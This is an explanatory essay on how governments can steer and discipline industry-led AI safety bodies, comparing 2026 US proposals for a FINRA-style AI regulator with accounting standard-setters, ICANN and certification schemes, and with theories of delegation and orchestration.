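# How governments can steer and discipline industry-led AI safety bodies

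## What industry-led AI safety bodies are and why governments rely on them

An industry-led AI safety body is a private organisation, run or funded mainly by AI developers, that sets safety standards, shares information about risks or checks whether companies comply. Governments turn to such bodies because the people who best understand the most capable AI models mostly work for the companies that build them, and a private body can hire from the same pool at similar pay. But a body that the industry staffs and funds may come to favour the companies it oversees, which scholars of regulation call capture. Accountants, internet engineers and timber traders have faced versions of this problem for decades. It became a practical question for AI in the United States in 2026, when companies, scholars and White House officials began to argue over what a private regulator of AI should look like.

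### Kinds of body

The best-known existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, a membership association of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical reports and short briefs on subjects such as testing models for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. Its founders and philanthropic partners put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research, and in 2025 the member firms agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. No law requires developers to join, and the Forum has no power to bind them, so it cannot fine a company or stop it from releasing a model.

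A verifier is an outside organisation that checks a developer's safety practices, for instance by testing a model before release or auditing whether the company followed its own published safety policy. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI agents can do, is one. Verifiers don't write rules for the industry, and they depend on developers for access. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described companies granting access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. The proposed FRONTIER Act would strengthen verifiers' position by licensing them.

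Technical standards committees are more formal and much slower. The main international one for AI is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies nominate its experts, many of whom work for companies. In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies can choose whether to adopt such a standard unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to write, which is a problem because the leading AI models change every few months.

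Most of the American debate of 2026 concerned another kind of body, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which does not yet exist for AI. An SRO is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. Nearly all the proposals for an AI SRO borrow from one example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers.

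### How an SRO works

FINRA is a private nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for the securities markets. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), founded in 1939, merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker that dislikes the rules cannot resign and carry on as before. FINRA's staff draft each new rule, its board approves it, and FINRA files the text with the SEC. The SEC publishes the draft for comment and then approves or rejects it. An approved rule binds every member with the force of law. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that the SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it supervises, but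 rarely uses this power to edit them.

FINRA's examiners then inspect the firms. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, which can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. Industry fees, not taxes, pay for the work. According to Thomas, FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. That balance may change. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to approve an industry majority, which would undo a safeguard dating from an enforcement action against NASD.

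FINRA differs from the Frontier Model Forum in that brokers must belong to it, its rules legally bind them, and a public agency can veto what it does. Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid, and horse racing. The grid's SRO, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, answers to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) gives a longer list of precedents, but the list is too broad. It includes the American Medical Association, even though membership is voluntary and state medical boards license and discipline doctors.

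The case for an AI SRO rests mostly on government's limited capacity. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which the legal scholar Kevin Frazier holds that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging whether developers' safeguards are adequate. Thomas takes roughly $1 million a year as the benchmark for hiring a high-quality AI engineer, and Congress does not write statutes that let civil servants earn that much. He concedes that, in theory, a statute could give an ordinary agency everything that makes an SRO attractive: salaries outside the civil-service scale, a levy on industry, quicker rulemaking and industry experts on technical committees. But Congress has never given a direct regulator that whole package, while it has repeatedly given it to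 SROs. Because this argument relies on Congress's past habits, it will be less convincing to anyone who thinks those habits could change.

Thomas gives another reason, more specific to the United States in 2026. As he reads the law after the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Any agency that regulates AI would therefore follow the politics of the White House, but the president could not dismiss the board of a private nonprofit. On this view, an SRO recovers some of the independence that public agencies have lost. Someone who wants elected officials to answer for decisions about catastrophic risk could see that independence as a defect.

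Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws a more sceptical lesson from finance. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* gives SROs a narrow role and leaves the main one to public oversight. Steele and Thomas differ on how much of the daily work the private body should do, but Thomas also wants a public agency above the SRO with power to enforce the rules directly.

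### The American proposals of 2026

Thomas, who had worked at the White House budget office, first proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI policy. Google's proposed a body structured like FINRA, called the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO).

Under Google's plan, a company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model, initially defined as one whose training took 10^26 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Google considers that count a poor measure of risk and wants to replace it promptly with a test of whether the model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each member would publish its own safety framework and, before releasing a materially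 new model, attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Independent auditors would check once a year. Their audits would at first be "procedural", checking whether the company had done what it promised, not whether the promises were good enough. Substantive audits would follow once the FARO had adopted technical standards to audit against. The company could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Google left the choice of supervisor open and named the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as candidates.

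President Trump's June executive order on promoting advanced AI innovation and security did not create an SRO. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes the order as a light-touch system of voluntary review that the government would build with AI companies. Google's paper says a FARO would complement, not replace, the early access that the order gives security agencies.

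Officials soon went beyond that light-touch approach. The same month, export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI changed one of its own models before release at the government's request. Both companies called the interventions excessive. These interventions gave the SRO idea much of its momentum, because developers now had a reason to prefer a standing regulator with known procedures to restrictions imposed without warning.

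On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US-led standards body for frontier AI. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the body would develop its test protocols with government agencies and the national laboratories. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Industry would provide most of the funding. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry down if necessary. That goes well beyond anything in Google's paper from the previous month. Satya Nadella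 of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised the plan.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal, but Trump had not yet seen it. The report left several things unclear, including what the regulator would test, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. Thomas, who published a detailed design on 30 July, thought the SEC an imperfect choice because, despite its unmatched experience of overseeing SROs, it lacks the technical expertise and security-clearance infrastructure to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that already tests frontier models.

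Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations were more willing than most to accept a body modeled on FINRA, and they argued that choosing this form was never the hard part. Some of the difficulties they listed have no counterpart in finance. No FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset, whereas a body that tests frontier models would quickly produce such findings, and its access to every developer's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies. Allied governments would hesitate to accept an American, industry-funded body as the arbiter of international standards. The science of measurement is also unsettled, so even an honest and well-funded examiner might not know what a passing result means. This last difficulty seems the most serious for the FINRA analogy, because an AI examiner has no fact to check that is as clear as whether a broker's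 client money is in the right account.

By August, Trump administration officials had circulated a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for the makers of state-of-the-art AI models, but the draft had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Accounts of the reason are largely consistent. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, relays a report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, advised Trump against a standards body. A Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was publicly opposed.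 It also reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved.

### Where the idea stands in December 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as the White House had asked the three companies to do. Later that month, The Information reported that they planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, developers' reports after safety incidents and the accreditation of outside auditors, Stan writes, but nobody has set out what enforcement powers it would have. According to 李, the working group had not settled whether the body should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, and did not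 expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-source developers.

The founders still cite FINRA as their model, but without a supervisor or a law that compels anyone to join, their body would be more like the Frontier Model Forum than FINRA. It would also find it harder than a supervised body to answer the complaint that the dominant American labs are forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made that accusation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He objected to who writes the guardrails and who gets to take part, not to guardrails as such.

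Meanwhile, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a looser, voluntary accord. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers could codify these steps later. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had resisted a new regulator, both signed, perhaps because the accord contains nothing a government could enforce. Each company is to arrange its own audit, and the accord creates no common body to write the auditors' standard.

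In early October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton supervised FINRA as chair of the SEC from 2017 to 2020, which may or may not incline him towards the model. The task force has 120 days to report (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026), so its findings are due around the start of February 2027.

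In early December 2026 the United States therefore has no SRO for AI, no statute that would create one and no signed order to do so. The nearest thing to a supervised private rule on AI safety is a stock exchange's proposal. *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), published in Traders Magazine on 1 December, announced proposals for annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting. American stock exchanges are themselves SROs and must file their rules with the SEC, so the proposal needs no new legislation. However, an exchange's listing rules bind only the companies that list there.

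### Older private bodies that governments rely on

Industry-led AI safety bodies are still at an early stage, so the evidence on how governments steer private rule-makers comes mostly from other fields. Accounting, the internet's naming system and sustainability certification have the longest records. The bodies in these fields differ in who runs them, and none exactly matches an association of AI developers.

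The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for American companies. The SEC has had legal authority over the accounts of listed companies since the 1930s, but it has left most of the rule-writing to private experts, and since 1973 it has relied on FASB. The board has seven full-time members, who must cut their ties with former employers. The trustees of a private foundation appoint them, and much of the board's funding comes from a fee on listed companies that Congress introduced in 2002. The SEC needed the board because accounting rules are intricate and need constant revision, and the profession had the people who could write them.

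Its international counterpart, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), began work in London in 2001. A private foundation runs it too, overseen by a monitoring board of public authorities. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards for all or most listed companies, and the European Union has required them for the consolidated accounts of its listed companies since 2005. Governments wanted investors to be able to compare companies across borders, and no world legislature existed to write common rules. The IASB cannot compel any country to use its standards, which become law only where governments adopt them into law.

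The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the system that translates names, such as website addresses, into the numeric addresses of machines. The internet's technical and business communities set it up as a California nonprofit in 1998, at the prompting of the US government. Companies that sell domain names pay most of its costs. Engineers, businesses and user groups help choose its board, and governments have an advisory committee. The naming system works only if everyone uses the same master list, and the US government did not want to run that list indefinitely or hand it to an intergovernmental organisation. It kept some control over ICANN through a contract until 2016.

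Certification schemes set a standard for growing or harvesting a product and have auditors certify the producers who meet it. For timber, environmental groups, foresters and traders founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit had failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. Environmental, social and economic interests each hold a third of its votes. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, founded in 2004, includes growers, manufacturers, retailers, banks and campaign groups. For biofuels, the European Union decided in 2009 that only those meeting sustainability criteria would count towards its renewable energy targets, and it accepted certificates from private schemes as evidence. Much of the raw material grows outside Europe, where European inspectors have no authority, but private auditors can visit a plantation with the owner's consent.

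Governments have used several tools to steer these bodies, and most have a proposed counterpart for AI. A government can endorse a private standard so that it carries legal effect. It can require companies to join a body, or offer them protection from liability or access to public contracts if they do. It can license and audit the verifiers, decide who funds the body, and appoint or approve board members. It can also work with the body under a contract that it may decline to renew, threaten to regulate if the industry does not act, and override the body's rules or decisions. Each tool also affects how much expertise the body can keep and how willing companies are to work with it.

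## The trade-off between expertise and control

A government that relies on a private body to oversee AI developers is governing them indirectly. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, 2015) presents a general theory of what governments gain and risk by doing this. In the theory, a governor wants to change how a target behaves and works through an intermediary. In American securities regulation, the SEC is the governor, FINRA is the intermediary and the brokers are the targets. For AI safety, the targets are the frontier developers.

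Governors use intermediaries that have something they lack themselves, often expertise or access to the target, and sometimes independence. For example, states admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency because they don't see the inspectors as agents of any one country. The theory distinguishes two ways of working with an intermediary, which differ in whether the governor can enforce its wishes.

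### Delegation and orchestration

In delegation, the governor grants an intermediary conditional authority. It pays the intermediary, monitors its work, punishes it for slacking and can take the authority back. These controls let the governor choose the most capable candidate and worry less about whether the candidate shares its aims. Delegation typically fails when a capable intermediary doesn't do what the governor wanted. From the 1980s, many municipalities hired private firms to run their water supplies under contracts that set the price, the quality and the upkeep of the pipes. Many of the firms still persistently underinvested in maintenance, and many municipalities later took the service back.

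In orchestration, the governor cannot command the intermediary, so it looks for one that already wants roughly the same thing. It then offers support, such as money, technical help, guidance or public endorsement. This support strengthens the intermediary and gives the governor modest leverage, because the governor can attach conditions. Since shared goals come first, the governor may have to settle for a weak partner. Foreign donors who wanted ethnic reconciliation in post-war Kosovo found willing partners in multi-ethnic local groups, but all sides despised those groups for staying neutral. The donors could do little about this, because the groups could have gained influence only by abandoning reconciliation.

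Real arrangements fall somewhere between these two models. Where they fall depends on whether the governor could withdraw the intermediary's authority and would be willing to accept the consequences. If not, the relationship is closer to orchestration, regardless of the terms of the contract or statute.

### When governments orchestrate

Abbott and colleagues expect orchestration from governors who have weak legal powers or face many veto players, meaning people or institutions that could block a formal grant of authority. They expect it more from democracies than from autocracies, whose rulers would rather abandon a goal than give up some control. It also suits a governor who wants to be able to deny responsibility later. Orchestration is less likely when a governor cares a great deal about the result, because that governor will be willing to pay and discipline an agent.

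Either delegation or orchestration can work when a governor has many able intermediaries to choose from. If there are only one or two, the governor cannot credibly threaten to replace an agent, and delegation tends to turn into orchestration.

American AI policy in late 2026 fits much of this pattern. With no statute or signed order, the White House asked three developers to set up a standards body themselves. Abbott writes in *Orchestration*, a chapter on climate policy, that governors often help create an intermediary when no suitable one exists, as the UN Environment Programme did with numerous environmental organisations. Abbott adds that even strong states turn to orchestration when binding action would be politically difficult or expensive. But the administration took dangerous AI capabilities seriously enough to use export controls in June, and a goal of that importance should favour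 delegation. It is also unclear whether the White House will offer the new body any support to which it could attach conditions.

When an intermediary's goals drift away from the orchestrator's, the orchestrator can withhold support and try persuasion, but it cannot compel the intermediary to change course. The intermediary may leave openly, or stay but make only symbolic gestures. Support can even speed up the drift. After the European Union created its single market in 1992, governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions. The banks came to depend less on their home markets, and in the early 2010s many lobbied to move banking oversight from the national to the European level.

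Orchestration also tends to fail when the task could seriously harm the intermediary's own interests. Early modern states that relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes had trouble taxing the notables themselves, which reduced revenue and made other taxpayers more resistant to paying. An industry-led AI safety body would be in an uncomfortably similar position, since it would have to police the companies that run it.

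How much this matters depends on the task. Developers and governments both want to hear about a newly discovered vulnerability, so a voluntary forum can share this information without compulsion. Such a forum is less likely to get companies to delay a profitable model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies underinvest in preparing for failures because the benefits spread across society, while the gains from speed and market share are private. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives two examples of competitive pressure: Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases because its rivals were not bound by one, and OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. A forum made up of these companies would face the same pressure. Still, Abbott and colleagues fairly defend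 orchestration by pointing out that, where delegation is not available, it should be compared with no governance at all.

### The governor's dilemma

A government should not necessarily delegate whenever it can. The same four scholars later argued, in a theory they call the governor's dilemma, that control has its own drawbacks.

An intermediary is useful because it has expertise, credibility, legitimacy or operational capacity that the governor needs. The governor comes to depend on it for results, which gives the intermediary bargaining power because it can withhold its help or cause trouble. The governor may respond by tightening control, for example by reviewing more decisions or giving staff closer instructions. The intermediary then has less freedom to use its abilities and less reason to develop them. In some cases control destroys what the governor wanted from the intermediary, as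 when investors doubt a central bank's promise of low inflation because ministers can easily overrule the bank.

Older theories treated this mainly as a problem of information, in which the agent knows more than its principal and takes advantage of it. The natural remedy is better monitoring. *Competence versus control* (2020), the four scholars' main statement of the dilemma, identifies a more basic problem of power, which monitoring cannot solve. In weapons procurement, for example, governments can see that a contractor is late and over budget, yet they rarely cancel the contract, because switching suppliers would waste money and embarrass them.

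FINRA's relationship with the SEC is somewhat similar. A bill before Congress would move FINRA's rulemaking, examination and enforcement powers into the SEC, but The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports that experts question whether the SEC has the resources and capacity to take them on. FINRA has 4,200 employees and the SEC about 4,100, according to the Washington Examiner's *The fifth branch of government needs to go*, an opinion piece hostile to FINRA. Even if the SEC watches FINRA closely, it would have to roughly double its staff to take over FINRA's work.

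A governor can therefore fail by exerting too much control or too little. *The governor's dilemma*, an earlier version of the argument by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, calls the results policy failure and control failure. Policy failure occurs when too much control leaves the intermediary too weak to solve the problem. An AI testing body might miss a dangerous capability because its best engineers had left or its staff were waiting for official instructions. Control failure occurs when a competent intermediary has enough freedom to pursue its own ends. The same testing body might set the pass mark at a level its members' models already reach.

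The balance can also shift over time. The securities law of 1934 left stock exchanges wide discretion. After gaps appeared in their self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC more power in 1975 to review and change their rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an AI SRO to face the same pressure. It argues that loose supervision would let a private regulator use public power without enough accountability, while tight supervision would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

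### How the EU designs its agencies

Rittberger, Ruffing and colleagues (2024), in *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, think legislators have more options than the dilemma suggests. Legislators can loosen control over an agency's leaders while keeping tight control over its work, or the reverse. An agency's leaders are independent if politicians have little say over who gets the jobs, how long they serve and whether they keep them. Its work is independent if the agency sets its own priorities, hires its own staff and takes decisions that others cannot overrule.

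The researchers used 24 items to score the founding laws of all 38 EU agencies on how independent the agencies' leaders and work were, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Both averaged 0.52, but scores varied with the agency's task. The six agencies that help write general rules, such as the European Banking Authority, scored highest on both. The seven that help decide whether particular products may be sold, such as the European Medicines Agency, had considerable freedom in their work but the least independent leaders. Rittberger and colleagues explain that the burden of a general rule is spread widely, whereas refusing a product hurts a particular company or country, so politicians want the leaders of product agencies to keep political preferences in mind.

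By contrast, agencies that carry out EU policy on the ground, and those that only gather information, mostly gave their leaders more independence than their work. Five of the 14 agencies that carry out policy did not follow this pattern.

The study is good evidence of how legislators try to manage the dilemma, but not of whether they succeed, because it measured formal rules and not whether the agencies became competent or stayed under control. Some of the groups are very small. All the agencies are public, so none had to regulate its own owners.

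The distinction is still useful for AI. A body that tests models before release would resemble the product-approval agencies, because a bad result falls on one company and one product. Thomas's July design for an AI SRO would instead give the body more independence over its board than over its rules. The supervisor could veto new board members but not remove sitting ones, and it would approve the SRO's rules and budget. Thomas reasonably wants to protect the board from partisan interference, but the design would give the government its firmest control over the technical rules, where it is likely to know least.

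### One test under both models

Suppose a government wants to find out whether new AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, and to keep any such model off the market until its safeguards work. It might first turn to a voluntary body like the Frontier Model Forum.

The government could start quickly because it would need no new law. It could offer the Forum advice from its own weapons scientists and publicly endorse the resulting test. In return, it would get help from people who know the models well. But it could not decide who takes part. According to Thomas, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major American frontier developer that did not belong to the Forum in April 2026.

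The forum's engineers would probably design a better test than officials could alone, since they know where a crude test would mislead. They would also choose the pass mark, with a fair idea of how their own next models would score. Each company would then test its own model, or let a verifier do so, and decide what to tell the government. The government would know more than before but would have trouble telling a full report from a selective one.

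If a model turned out to be dangerous, its developer would decide what to do. Many developers would delay the release, out of conscience or fear of bad publicity. If a developer released the model anyway, the government could withdraw its endorsement, but this might also end the cooperation through which it had learned of the danger. Otherwise it would have to use powers designed for other purposes, such as export controls.

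A supervised SRO takes much longer to set up than a forum, because a legislature has to create the supervisor, require companies to join and exempt their cooperation from antitrust law. Any of these steps could fail. If they all succeed, the test applies to every frontier developer, including those that would have stayed out of a forum.

SRO staff would draft the biological test, with help from engineers on loan from the companies, and the supervisor would approve or reject it. This would give the government the final say over the pass mark, but it would slow the process somewhat, and officials would have to judge a test written by people who may be better paid and better informed than they are. At FINRA, minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. A similar track for new test questions could limit the delay, though someone would have to decide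 which changes are minor.

The SRO's examiners could demand a company's records and test the models it uses only internally, so the government would no longer depend on what companies volunteer. But engineers might be less candid with examiners, and consult a lawyer before sharing doubts they would have mentioned to colleagues in a forum.

The largest gain comes when a model fails. In a similar example in Thomas's April article, the SRO suspends the model and fines the developer, and the supervising agency could go to court if the SRO did nothing. But there would be only one such body, with perhaps a dozen members. If it became lax, the government could threaten to dismiss it only if someone else could run the tests. Otherwise, the government could only use persuasion, even though the statute described the arrangement as delegation. A government with its own competent testers, as the United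 States has at CAISI, is in a stronger position with either kind of body.

### Whether a private body is needed at all

The government could also give the whole job to an agency. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever grant one the pay and fast procedures it would need, but Congress has sometimes departed from its usual terms for fields it considers important. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency all set pay outside the general civil-service scale, and none relies on annual appropriations. They still pay engineers far less than the $1 million a year that Thomas has in mind.

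Thomas also accepts that a full SRO needs legislation, so the choice is between two laws that Congress has not passed. He may be right that an SRO would be easier to pass, because safety advocates would get enforceable rules and companies would help write them. But ease of passage is little evidence of which regulator would do the job better.

Speed is a weaker argument for an SRO than it first appears. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*, in discussing an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, notes that statutes often set broad goals and leave the technical details to agency rules. Such an agency would not need a new law for every generation of models. An SRO's major rules would still need public comment and the supervisor's approval. The SRO would be quicker mainly with minor updates, and Congress could let an agency make those on the same terms.

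Expertise is the better argument for a self-regulatory organization (SRO), because much of what a regulator needs to know about a model is either proprietary or known only to the people who built it. But governments have some expertise of their own. CAISI already tests frontier models, and Kevin Frazier, in an abstract reproduced on Legal Theory Blog, cites tests by the UK AI Safety Institute, another government body, as evidence that the risks are real. Governments would still need their own experts to supervise an SRO, because without them they could only approve whatever it sent.

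A private regulator also brings legal risks. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contends that FINRA is unconstitutional, and a court that agreed would probably also find an AI body modeled on FINRA unconstitutional. A public agency would avoid that objection, though companies would probably raise others.

The Cato Institute proposes dividing the work among several specialised private bodies, which would develop tests and audit companies, each under an agency that already knows the field. The body for biological risks, for example, might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. Any decision to punish a company or suspend a model would stay with an agency or take effect only after prompt agency review. If one evaluator became lax, the government could use a competitor, which it could not do with a single SRO. But companies could also look for the most lenient evaluator, a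 danger the Institute acknowledges, and a small number of experts would be divided among more bodies.

Thomas's evidence therefore supports a claim about what is practical in the United States more than a claim that a private body is necessary. The case for a private body is strongest for designing and running tests, where scarce engineers make the most difference. It is much weaker for fining companies or blocking releases, which depend more on legal authority than on rare technical skill.

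## Endorsing private standards in law

A government can use a private body's technical tests without giving that body power over companies by writing the tests into its own law. Endorsement is an official act that gives a private standard legal effect, or gives legal benefits to companies that follow it. The private body still does the work for which it has the best people, while the state keeps the power to punish. How much control the government keeps depends largely on whether it endorses one particular text, everything a body will write in future, or a document that each company writes for itself.

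### How endorsement works

A private body writes a standard and publishes it, usually after consulting companies and the public. The standard has no legal force until officials have compared it with criteria the legislature has already set and decided to adopt all or part of it. They often get help from outside experts, because otherwise they would have only the body's own account of what the standard does. They may also refuse the standard. If they adopt it, a regulation or a notice in an official journal gives it legal effect. Some endorsed standards bind companies directly, while others stay optional but give companies that follow them an advantage, such as a presumption that they have obeyed the law.

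Officials must also decide whether to adopt a fixed version of the body's standard, in which case each revision needs a new official decision, or to have the body's later revisions apply automatically.

Suppose a private body publishes version 1 of a test for whether an AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The test has 300 written questions, and a developer whose model answers more than 30% of them correctly must add safeguards before release. A legislature makes the test compulsory.

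If the statute names version 1 of the body's written test, the requirement will soon be out of date. Models will learn to work as agents that plan laboratory procedures and order materials, which written questions don't measure. The body will publish version 2 with practical tasks, but the law will still require only version 1. A developer can then comply by passing a test that its own engineers consider obsolete, and may later cite the result in court as evidence that it took reasonable care.

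If the statute instead refers to whichever version is current, version 2 binds developers at once. But suppose the next generation of models scores 40% on the written questions. The body, whose members built those models, could then loosen the law by raising the limit to 50%, without any official deciding to loosen it.

A government could let a new version of a standard take effect after, say, 60 days unless the supervisor objects, but require explicit approval for any change that makes the test easier to pass. The supervisor would need staff who can recognise such changes, because a new way of scoring answers can make the test easier while looking like a technical correction. In the United States, automatic adoption also invites the constitutional objection that a private body is making law, which critics already raise about FINRA.

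### International accounting standards in the EU

The EU chose fixed versions when it made the IASB's international standards compulsory for listed companies. *IFRS accounting standards adopted by the European Union* (2026), a guide by the accounting firm EY, reports that the European Commission wanted its own check because it thought it politically and legally wrong to delegate standard-setting "unconditionally and irrevocably" to a private organisation over which it had no influence.

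The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) sets the criteria for endorsing an accounting standard. The standard must be consistent with accounts that give a true and fair view of a company's finances, and produce information that is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable. It must also be "conducive to the European public good", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any policy concern. An expert group, the European Financial Reporting Advisory Group, advises the European Commission on each new standard. If the Commission wants to endorse the standard, it drafts a regulation and submits it to a committee of member-state representatives. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then have three months to object.

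The EU took almost two years to adopt IFRS 18, the IASB's new standard on how companies present their results. The IASB issued it in April 2024, the expert group gave its advice in May 2025, the committee voted that September, and the regulation appeared in February 2026. XBRL International's *EU officially adopts IFRS 18* (2026) points out that European companies lost nothing by the wait, because the standard applies worldwide only from January 2027. Such a slow procedure would suit AI tests badly, since a test might be obsolete before it became law.

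The EU has seldom refused to endorse an international accounting standard. The best-known exception is IAS 39, which covers loans, deposits, derivatives and other financial instruments. Two parts of it were still in dispute when more than 7,000 listed companies were due to switch to the international standards in January 2005.

One dispute was over the "full fair value option", which let a company record any financial asset or liability at its current market value. The European Central Bank and banking supervisors objected. Oddly, the option allowed a company in trouble to report a gain because the market value of its own debt had fallen. The other dispute was over hedging. A bank can protect itself against a change in interest rates by buying a contract that gains value if its other business loses value. Hedge accounting lets the bank report the gain and the loss together, which keeps its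 profits steadier. European banks complained that IAS 39 stopped them from using hedge accounting for core deposits, the money that customers could withdraw at any time but mostly leave in their accounts.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum of the Commission Services* (2004) says the EU could exempt banks from all of IAS 39, postpone the standard, or adopt it without the disputed provisions. The Commission chose the third option because exempting banks would have removed far more of the standard and a delay would have rewarded companies that had not prepared. A qualified majority of member states agreed in October, and the Commission adopted the rest of the standard on 19 November 2004. Ireland, Denmark and Malta voted against and the United Kingdom abstained, according to Agence Europe's *95% of IAS 39 International Accounting Standard adopted* (2004).

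The Commission removed provisions but wrote no replacements. It also held that it could adopt part of a standard only if that part was distinct enough to work without the rest. Under the same limit, officials could drop the cyber module from a set of AI safety tests and keep the biological one, but they could not remove a pass mark they thought too lenient, because the test could then no longer produce a pass or fail result.

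The IASB narrowed the fair value option, and the EU adopted the new text in November 2005, ending that omission. It is unclear how much the EU's veto contributed, because the IASB had already published a draft of the narrower option in April 2004, before the EU left anything out. When the European Commission announced the change, its commissioner Charlie McCreevy said that both omissions "were always intended to be exceptional and temporary". The Commission had hoped to settle the hedging dispute by September 2005, but according to EY, that omission was still in force at the end of 2025. It matters to few companies, as the IFRS Foundation's *European Union* (2024) notes, but it shows how easily a temporary omission becomes permanent when nobody has to renew it.

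The case also shows that a public veto can serve the industry rather than the public. Central bankers and supervisors objected to fair value, but the objection to the hedging rules came from banks, which those rules would have constrained. The banks failed to persuade the private body, then got what they wanted from the public one. AI developers who lost an argument inside a standards body could likewise turn to a government.

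### The SEC's recognition of FASB

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) endorses the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) rather than each standard it issues. For almost thirty years, the SEC relied on FASB without statutory criteria for such a body. Congress set criteria in section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

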